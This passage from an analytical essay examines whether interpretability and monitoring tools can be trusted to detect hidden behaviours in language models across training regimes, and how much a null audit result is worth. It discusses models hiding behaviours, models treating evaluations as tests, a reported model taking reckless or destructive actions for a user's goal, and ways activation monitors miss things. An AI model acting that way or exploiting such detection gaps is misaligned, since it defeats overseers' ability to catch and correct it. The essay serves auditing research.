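The exponent α is smaller when the tail is heavier. At α = 2, eigenvalues of size 20 are a hundredth as common as those of size 2, while at α = 4 they are a ten-thousandth as common. The calculation takes only one matrix decomposition and one curve fit per layer, and the open-source program WeightWatcher automates it. But the result is sensitive to the choice of where the tail begins.

According to the theory behind the measure, a layer with α above about 5 or 6 is close to random, and one with α between 2 and that level has learned useful structure. The ideal value is 2, and lower values indicate overfitting.

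Prakash and Martin tested this on a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 examples, without weight decay. After the network grokked, they kept training it to ten million steps, far longer than usual, and test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late collapse *anti-grokking*.

| Training steps | Test accuracy | Average α |
|---|---|---|
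| About 100,000 | Low | 4.0 |
| About 1 million | At its peak | 2.9 |
| About 10 million | About 50% | 1.1 |

In this network, α separates two states with similar training accuracy and poor test accuracy, and it can be computed without any data. The other measures tested, such as the size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons, did not clearly distinguish the collapse.

The exponent is less reliable than it appears from these numbers. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), a longer version of the study, adds a transformer that learns modular addition. The transformer's test accuracy also collapsed, but in the layer the paper describes, α rose to about 3.1 instead of falling below 2. The longer paper also treats the digit network's drop below 2 as following the collapse, whereas the first paper presents it as an early warning.

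An independent test adds to the doubts. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) measured α at 11 checkpoints of a transformer that learned modular addition. Before training, α was 2.07, although the theory predicts a value above 5. It fell to 1.39 by epoch 500, around the time the network generalised, and then stayed below about 1.5. An auditor who took a value below 2 as a sign of overfitting would have misjudged the network throughout the period when it worked well. The test was a single run, but it used the same kind of task and architecture as Prakash and Martin's second experiment.

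In the longer paper, Prakash and Martin rely mainly on a second measure, *correlation traps*. They randomly shuffle the entries of the weight matrix, which destroys any learned pattern, and recalculate the eigenvalues. For a random matrix with N rows, M columns and entries of variance σ², nearly all eigenvalues should lie below

σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

A trap is an eigenvalue far above this limit. The digit network had no traps at peak accuracy. After the collapse, it had an average of 7.5 in its first layer and one in its second. With a small amount of weight decay, traps also appeared in both layers, but test accuracy fell only slightly. A trap may therefore indicate a serious failure or a minor one.

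Prakash and Martin also report that OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have unusually many layers with α below 2, and suggest that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways. They did not link those layers to any fault in the models' behaviour. Given Verma's result, low α values alone are no reason for concern.

Simpler statistics can also help. Schürholt and colleagues summarised each layer's weights by values such as the mean and quantiles, then fitted a linear model that predicts a network's position on the map. For one type of image classifier, they report the share of variance explained on networks held out from the fit:

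| Predicted quantity | Range across four image datasets |
|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Curvature | 0.48 to 0.79 |
| Similarity between seeds | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Mode connectivity | −2.93 to 0.81 |

A negative value means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. The predictions were least accurate for the two measurements that an auditor can't make on a single model. The linear model also learned from hundreds of similar networks, which an auditor of a large language model would not usually have.

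### With the weights and the data

Access to the training data allows the auditor to estimate the *local learning coefficient*, which earlier sections used as a measure of complexity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting the weight settings near the trained one that work almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. For small ε, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

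V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the coefficient. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the volume shrinks much more slowly as ε falls. A low coefficient means that the weights can vary in many ways without harming the fit, which Lau and colleagues interpret as a simpler solution.

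Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near their trained values, using noisy training steps with a pull back towards the start, and calculate

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and an average rise in loss of 0.05, the estimate is about 54. Each sample costs about as much as one training step. Verma took 600 samples per checkpoint, so the method is affordable for anyone who can afford a short fine-tuning run.

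The coefficient can differ between models that have nearly the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most runs ended with a training loss near zero, but higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower coefficients and better test accuracy. In terms of the map, the coefficient fell as the temperature rose.

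The estimates are harder to trust in large transformers because the true coefficient is unknown. For deep linear networks, theory gives the true coefficient, and Lau and colleagues' estimates were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) likewise uses networks with known coefficients to compare sampling methods.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked the coefficient estimates indirectly on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They stored the weights at lower and lower precision until the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients tolerated less compression, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates track something real about complexity. However, they still depend on the sampler's settings, and *Using physics-inspired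 Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that these needed tuning before the results were numerically stable.

A single value of λ doesn't identify a regime, because λ fell as Bereska and colleagues' network generalised but rose with each sudden improvement in Chen and colleagues' superposition model. An auditor would need to compare it with values from similar networks whose regimes are known. The coefficient also summarises all the weights together, so a hidden behaviour that depends on a few of them might barely change it.

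### With saved checkpoints

Checkpoints let the auditor see how a measurement changed during training. Studies from 2026 propose several signals based on such changes, mostly tested on small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

Verma compared the attention heads within each layer of a transformer. The main measure is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention patterns, averaged over all pairs of heads. A second measure is how much the heads differ in how evenly they distribute their attention. Both use numbers the network calculates anyway, and they added about 3 per cent to training time.

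Verma's main sweep used 210 runs of a transformer with 820,000 parameters and found three regimes of weight decay. Below about 0.016, most networks only memorised. Between 0.1 and 2, roughly 90 to 100 per cent generalised, and they did so sooner at higher weight decay. At 10, all the heads became identical and the network failed.

Within a run, the similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time the network generalised, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy stayed high. In one run of 20,000 epochs, it returned to about 0.99 as test accuracy collapsed to 46 per cent. A reading of 0.99 can therefore accompany either success or failure, and an auditor needs the earlier checkpoints to tell which. The late collapse was also hard to predict from the settings, since four of 20 long runs ended in failure.

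Verma tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict which networks would go on to generalise and stay accurate. A classifier trained on 998 runs reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 on 50 new runs that used different weight decay values, below the target of 0.85 that Verma had set in advance. The classifier's most useful input was the weight decay.

The regimes also shifted with model size. At a weight decay of 1, the small transformer generalised reliably, but one with 85 million parameters collapsed by epoch 3,000, with a head similarity of exactly 1. Head similarity did reveal this failure, but someone relying on the small model's results would have expected success. A further 280 runs, across four arithmetic operations and two model sizes, confirmed that more weight decay helps over the range from 0.003 to 0.07. The estimated boundary was about 0.008 for the small model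 and 0.013 for the medium one, with overlapping margins of error. The transformer results are based on 1,120 runs in total.

For advance warning of generalisation, the most detailed evidence comes from Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. Xu takes two batches of training examples, A and B, and updates the network on A and then B. Starting again from the same weights, Xu updates it on B and then A. Where the loss surface is curved, the order affects the result. The *commutator defect* is

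D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the final weights for the two orders, g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches, and η is the step size. Each pair of batches takes four gradient calculations, and Xu uses the median of nine pairs, so one measurement costs about as much as 36 training steps.

Xu dates the onset of the change to the first step at which D is above 20 and more than ten times its early value. At a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came before generalisation in all 12 runs that generalised (four operations with three seeds each). It came 600 to 1,600 steps earlier, with an average of 1,117, in runs that took about 1,900 to 3,400 steps to generalise.

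The signal also produces false alarms. Models trained on two harder operations never generalised, but their defect still grew 30- to 50-fold. In runs that did generalise, it grew at least 513-fold, so the two groups are easy to separate after training, but their curves overlapped during training.

The lead time also varies enormously with the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Lead time as a share of the time to generalise |
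|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 95% |
| 0.0001 | 92% |
| 0.0003 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 43% |
| 0.003 | 24% |

At the lowest learning rate, the onset came about 128,000 steps before generalisation. An alarm could therefore mean that a change is a few hundred steps away, more than a hundred thousand steps away or not coming at all. At high learning rates, the alarm may also miss a change. Xu's analysis of lead times includes 43 runs with a detectable onset, although four operations, six learning rates and three seeds should have produced 72 runs that generalised.

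Xu also tested whether the defect causes generalisation. Pushing the weights in the directions that the defect picks out did not make networks generalise sooner, so the defect is better understood as a symptom of the change than as its cause.

A third signal shows that such measures can easily pick up differences between architectures. In *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, Jithendrakumar (2026) counted sudden changes in how well an image classifier's activations separate the classes. Across 75 runs, those with more changes tended to have lower test accuracy, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.87 on two standard datasets but only −0.45 on a harder one and −0.19 on corrupted images. However, the deeper networks had more changes and were usually less accurate, and the relationship mostly disappeared among networks with the same architecture.

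The signals in all of these studies predict test accuracy or when it changes. An auditor can measure test accuracy directly on a finished model, and none of the signals has been shown to predict whether an interpretability tool works.

### With the means to retrain

An auditor who can train new networks doesn't have to rely on a general-purpose signal. The auditor can measure how the tool's accuracy varies around the audited model's settings:

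1. **Choose the grid.** Start from the developer's settings and vary the ones most likely to move the model between regimes, such as weight decay, learning rate and the ratio of data to model size.
2. **Train small copies.** Use the same architecture and a sample of the same data, with several seeds at every point on the grid.
3. **Plant known features or behaviours in every copy.** The planting method should resemble the developer's own training, and the behaviours should be equally strong in all copies, since both affect how easily tools find them.
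4. **Score the tool.** Compare its readings with what was planted, and compare the results with those of an auditor who sees only the outputs.
5. **Measure the regime.** Calculate the spectral exponent, the local learning coefficient and any other signal that is also available for the audited model. Then check on copies held out from the analysis whether these signals predict the tool's score.
6. **Locate the audited model.** Find its position from its settings, and separately from its signals.

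If the settings and the signals point to the same part of the grid and the tool scores well on all the copies nearby, the auditor has some reason to trust the tool's reading. If scores differ widely between neighbouring points or between seeds at the same point, the audited model may be near a boundary, and the reading deserves little weight. If the settings and the signals point to different parts of the grid, the copies probably don't represent the audited model.

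Step 5 makes the signals usable for an auditor. A spectral exponent of 1.8 means little by itself. It would mean more if the tool had found the planted features in nearly every copy with an exponent above 2 and in few copies with a lower one. None of the studies in this section made that comparison.

The full procedure requires the developer's cooperation, because the auditor needs the architecture, a representative sample of the data, the settings for every stage of training and enough computing power to use them. Someone who has only the weights can't build the grid and can at most compare the model's spectral exponents with those of similar public models.

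### Where the procedure breaks

Developers often don't disclose their training settings. If five settings are unknown and the auditor tries three values of each, the grid has 243 combinations before varying the random seed. Inferring the settings from the weights would shrink the grid, but the auditor would need a collection of similar networks to learn how.

Even complete disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, because the settings don't always determine the regime. Runs with identical settings succeeded or failed depending on the choice of training pairs in Tian and colleagues' experiments and on the random seed in Zhao and colleagues'. When this happens, an auditor can learn from the copies how often each outcome occurs at the audited model's settings, but not which outcome that model had.

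Cost limits how closely the copies can resemble the original. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so a copy with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the data costs a ten-thousandth as much. A grid of 25 combinations with five seeds each requires 125 copies, which would cost 1.25 per cent of the original training run. If the copies instead had a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data, the same grid would cost 1.25 times as much as the original run. An auditor will therefore usually have to work with copies far smaller than the audited model, and some behaviours may not appear in them.

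This matters more because the boundaries can move as models grow, as Verma's 85-million-parameter transformer shows. They also depend on the architecture. On the same arithmetic task, Verma found a boundary at a weight decay of 0.051 for a network without attention and 0.014 for Mamba, a design that processes text with a running memory. Kataria's sweep suggested a value near 1, though part of the disagreement may come from different limits on training time.

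Schürholt and colleagues argue from scaling laws that the phases of their small GPT-2 models should carry over to much larger ones, provided that the amount of data grows in the right proportion. This is an extrapolation, and work on the best learning rate gives a reason for caution. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) assumes that the best setting follows a power law in model size and data, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the line is nearly straight over limited ranges but bends at larger scales. A regime boundary is a different quantity from the best learning rate, but it could bend in the same way. An auditor who extended a straight line from small copies could then put the audited model in the wrong regime.

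The auditor can test for this by training copies at several sizes, predicting the boundary at the largest size from the smaller ones, and checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the grid is weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger. In that case, the auditor can fine-tune a copy of the audited model to plant a known feature and check whether the tool finds it. This avoids the problem of scale, but it tests the tool on a feature added by fine-tuning, while the behaviour the auditor is looking for may have formed much earlier in training.

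## How far a tool's test record can be trusted on a new model

An auditor who can't tell which regime a model is in still has to decide what it means when a tool finds nothing. The usual argument is that the tool found most of the behaviours planted in test models, so if it finds none in the audited model, there are probably none there.

This argument relies on the unstated premise that the tool would detect a hidden behaviour in the audited model about as often as it did in the test models. If the tool's accuracy depends on the training regime, and the audited model was trained under a different regime from the test models, the premise is false even though the test results are correct. The premise can also be false when the regime is the same, because a behaviour that arose by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

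### What a null result is worth

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the tool never raises a false alarm. The tool detects 95 per cent of hidden behaviours in an "easy" regime, but only 20 per cent in a "hard" regime. The auditor believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the model is in the easy regime, and assumes that hidden behaviours are equally common in both.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 such models have a hidden behaviour. If all 10,000 are in the easy regime, the tool misses 50 hidden behaviours. It also returns a null result for the 9,000 clean models, so 50 of the 9,050 models with a null result, or about 0.6 per cent, have a hidden behaviour. The other rows of the table use the same method, and the last two add a separate test that identifies the regime correctly 90 per cent of the time.

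| What the auditor knows | Hidden behaviours missed | Models with a null result | Chance of a hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is in the easy regime | 50 | 9,050 | 0.6% |
| The model is in the hard regime | 800 | 9,800 | 8.2% |
| 80% chance of the easy regime | 200 | 9,200 | 2.2% |
| As above, and the regime test reports "easy" | 52 | 6,712 | 0.8% |
| As above, and the regime test reports "hard" | 148 | 2,488 | 5.9% |

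An auditor who relied on the easy regime's test record would report 0.6 per cent instead of the correct 2.2 per cent. An "easy" result from the regime test removes most of that difference. The 90 per cent accuracy is hypothetical, because none of the signals in the previous section has a known accuracy for this purpose.

The hard regime contains a fifth of the models but accounts for 160 of the 200 misses. Raising detection there from 20 to 60 per cent would lower the 2.2 per cent to 1.3 per cent, while making the tool perfect in the easy regime would only lower it to 1.7 per cent. At these detection rates, the hard regime accounts for most of the misses whenever its probability exceeds about 6 per cent. The initial estimate of 10 per cent matters just as much for the final figure, since halving it roughly halves every result, but improving the tool would not make that estimate more accurate.

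Two of the assumptions are generous. One is that hidden behaviours are equally common in both regimes. If 5 per cent of models in the easy regime have one and 30 per cent in the hard regime, the overall rate is still 10 per cent. But the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour after a null result rises from 2.2 to 5.3 per cent, because hidden behaviours are then more common where the tool is more likely to miss them.

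The other is the detection rate of 95 per cent. In the AuditBench experiments, the AI investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained in one way and 22.2 per cent on models trained in another. With those detection rates, and still no false alarms, a null result would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent only as far as 5.1 and 8.0 per cent respectively.

Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because both attempts take place in the same regime. In the example, the chance of missing a hidden behaviour twice is 13 per cent, even if the misses are otherwise independent, and the final figure is 1.4 per cent. An auditor who used only the average detection rate of 80 per cent would calculate these as 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) and 0.4 per cent. The same problem arises with several tools if they all fail in the same regime.

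### How laboratories use the tools

Laboratories already make arguments of this kind, though they don't base them on interpretability alone. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of customers in April. Anthropic argues that if its earlier models had been coherently pursuing harmful goals, it would have seen warning signs while those models were in use, so its development process tends to produce models without such goals. It describes its "limited" interpretability work on recent models as further reassurance.

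Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor more than earlier releases had. It had also tried to train misaligned models deliberately, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said "significantly limits" its confidence that the finding applies to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was right to be cautious about the difference in capability, but new models can differ from old ones in other ways too. The models Szablewski and colleagues tested were the same size and showed their quirks at similar rates, yet the tools' accuracy still depended on how each model was trained.

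Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, which concern earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the models in question and the assessment of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if their failures would be independent, but a change of regime could undermine the evidence from both earlier models and training experiments. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

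In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Evidence from the models' behaviour prompted the change, as incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty.

Interpretability has had a clearer role in explaining behaviour that auditors have already seen. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware of doing something wrong. The reliability of a claim like this depends on how often the tool gives false alarms, while the reliability of a null result depends on how often it misses things, so a tool can be good enough for one purpose and not the other.

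### A tool from Anthropic's audits

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The tool, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

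The tool has led to at least one real discovery. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English and paired with untranslated answers.

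The tool's detection rate is much harder to establish. One of its main uses is to find cases where a model treats a situation as a test without saying so, but nobody can directly observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made inputs more or less realistic, and the tool's readings changed as expected. This shows that the tool responds to something related to test awareness, but not how often it misses test awareness. The tool's descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model is reading, and further training did not reduce them.

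The quantitative tests cover three models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers chose each NLA's settings "pragmatically" and describe the results as separate demonstrations, not a controlled comparison. The tool for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two but did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions reveal. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore not a safe way to predict how informative the tool will be on another model.

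In a more demanding test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with an NLA found the cause of its misalignment more often than those without. But the test used only one such model, and repeated runs on one model don't measure how much success varies between models. Both halves of an NLA also start as copies of the model under study, so each new model needs a new NLA, and the test record comes from a different model and, strictly speaking, a different tool.

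Comparisons between models are also reliable only if the tools are equally sensitive on each model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32, 35 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The rise could also come from a change in the tools' sensitivity. If the true share were 54 per cent for every model, an increase in sensitivity from 60 to 80 per cent would raise the reported figure from 32 to 43 per cent.

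### Reliance and disclosure

The incentive to rely on interpretability tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly.

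OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers and investigators and then by people. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The recorded incidents are real, but they include only behaviour that somebody has already noticed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

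To judge whether a test record applies to a new model, an outsider would need to know how both the test models and the new model were trained. Companies disclose only part of this. To protect intellectual property, Anthropic redacted parts of the April assessment's passages on continuity between models and on its attempts to train misaligned models. Its internal stress-testing team has access to the full text, and some external reviewers are to receive it.

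Fraser-Taliente and colleagues disclose more about the tool than about the models. They explain how they trained the NLAs, name the three Claude models and give the relative depth of the layer they read. They don't vary the training of the Claude models, so their results can't show which training conditions the tool depends on. But they have released their code and NLAs for several open models, which other researchers could use to measure how well the tool detects the same planted behaviour in models with different training.

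*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods for Mythos Preview, says that the sparse autoencoder came from a snapshot of the model taken in post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. An auditor would want to know how much training followed that snapshot, and whether anyone tested the autoencoder again on the final model.

### Guarantees, theory and practical tests

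Researchers disagree about how to make tools more trustworthy. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want tools with mathematical guarantees. They propose adapting *renormalisation*, a framework from physics for describing a system at a coarser scale while tracking how the omitted details affect the result. A tool built this way would describe a network at a chosen level of detail and give an upper limit on how much the omitted details could affect the result.

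A worst-case limit would be valuable because it would have to include failures on rare behaviours, which an average score can hide. Suppose a hidden trigger occurs in one input in a thousand, and an SAE explains none of the variation in the activations for those inputs. If the activations vary as much there as elsewhere, the overall share of variance explained falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

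However, the paper sets out a research programme, not a finished tool. It aims for guarantees "or at least diagnostics", and the right notion of scale for a neural network is still an open question. Any guarantee would also have conditions. For example, the compressed-sensing theorem guarantees recovery only if the dictionary of features is known, and an auditor doesn't know it. Greenspan and colleagues themselves regard hyperparameters as control parameters that select broad regimes, so an auditor might still have to check whether a guarantee applies to a particular model's regime.

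*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of training is emerging from solvable models, simple empirical laws and a better understanding of hyperparameters. Simon and colleagues expect this theory to predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving worst-case limits, and to state where it stops applying. Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so its predictions are unusually easy to test.

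The theory appeals to auditors because it could supply the assumptions their tools depend on. It might predict from the training settings whether a network's neurons match individual features, or how many features share each dimension. This is a realistic hope, since theory already helps developers carry hyperparameters over from small models to large ones.

The theory mainly concerns coarse statistics of the whole network, but a hidden behaviour may depend on a tiny part of it. Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Researchers often test tools on such networks because those are the ones whose true features they know. A successful theory of large models might therefore be little help in predicting whether these test results carry over to them.

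Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends tasks that stand in for important safety problems and that researchers can test on today's models.

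One argument for this approach is that the calculation above requires a detection rate for realistic models, and so far only experiments have provided one. Experiments can also reveal when a tool that works in theory gives an auditor no advantage over reading the outputs. The discovery of the mistranslated training data shows that a tool can be useful long before anyone has a complete theory of what it measures.

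A collection of successful investigations doesn't give a detection rate, because the behaviours that investigators miss usually stay unknown. Testing a tool on deliberately planted behaviours does give a rate, but it applies only to the models tested, and the training method can change it by a factor of two or more.

At present, practical tests deserve most of an auditor's effort, because neither the proposed guarantees nor the science of training yet provides a number for the calculation. The tests need to deliberately cover several regimes, and theory can help decide which settings to vary. Even a weak guarantee would help. If a tool were guaranteed to detect at least 60 per cent of hidden behaviours in every regime, the chance that the model in the example had a hidden behaviour after a null result would be at most 4.3 per cent, however uncertain the auditor was about the regime.

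### What a validation report should contain

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability. A validation report can reduce that risk by giving readers enough information to judge whether the test record applies to the audited model. It should contain:

- the tool's version, settings and random seeds, and the exact model snapshot on which its developers trained it;
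- the architecture, size and training settings of the test models, with the method used to plant each behaviour and how often the behaviour appears;
- the number of planted behaviours that the tool found and missed in each regime, and its false alarms on clean models;
- the standard of success (recovery, a causal test or discovery) and the score of an auditor who sees only the outputs;
- any test models that the researchers excluded, with the reasons;
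- the audited model's settings and diagnostic signals next to the range covered by the tests, and any training that followed the snapshot;
- the probability of a hidden behaviour after a null result, with the initial estimate and the chance assigned to an untested regime.

Researchers need to report results separately for each regime because the overall rate depends on how many models they test from each. If they test 180 models from the easy regime and 20 from the hard one, then at the rates in the example the tool finds 171 planted behaviours in the easy regime and 4 in the hard one, or 87.5 per cent overall. An auditor who applied that figure to a model in the hard regime would put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 1.4 per cent instead of 8.2 per cent.

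The number of test models matters too. If a tool finds all 20 behaviours planted in one regime, its true detection rate could be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a claim that the detection rate is at least 95 per cent, the tool needs 59 successes without a miss. These figures assume independent tests, so 59 copies of one base model with similar training data would provide less evidence than 59 independent models.

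Developers who don't want to publish their training settings could give the full details to external reviewers, as Anthropic plans to do with its redacted text, and publish the reviewers' judgement of whether the audited model falls within the tested range. If the model falls outside that range, the report should list the detection rate as unknown and show the result for several possible rates, including zero. At a detection rate of zero, a null result leaves the chance of a hidden behaviour at the original 10 per cent.
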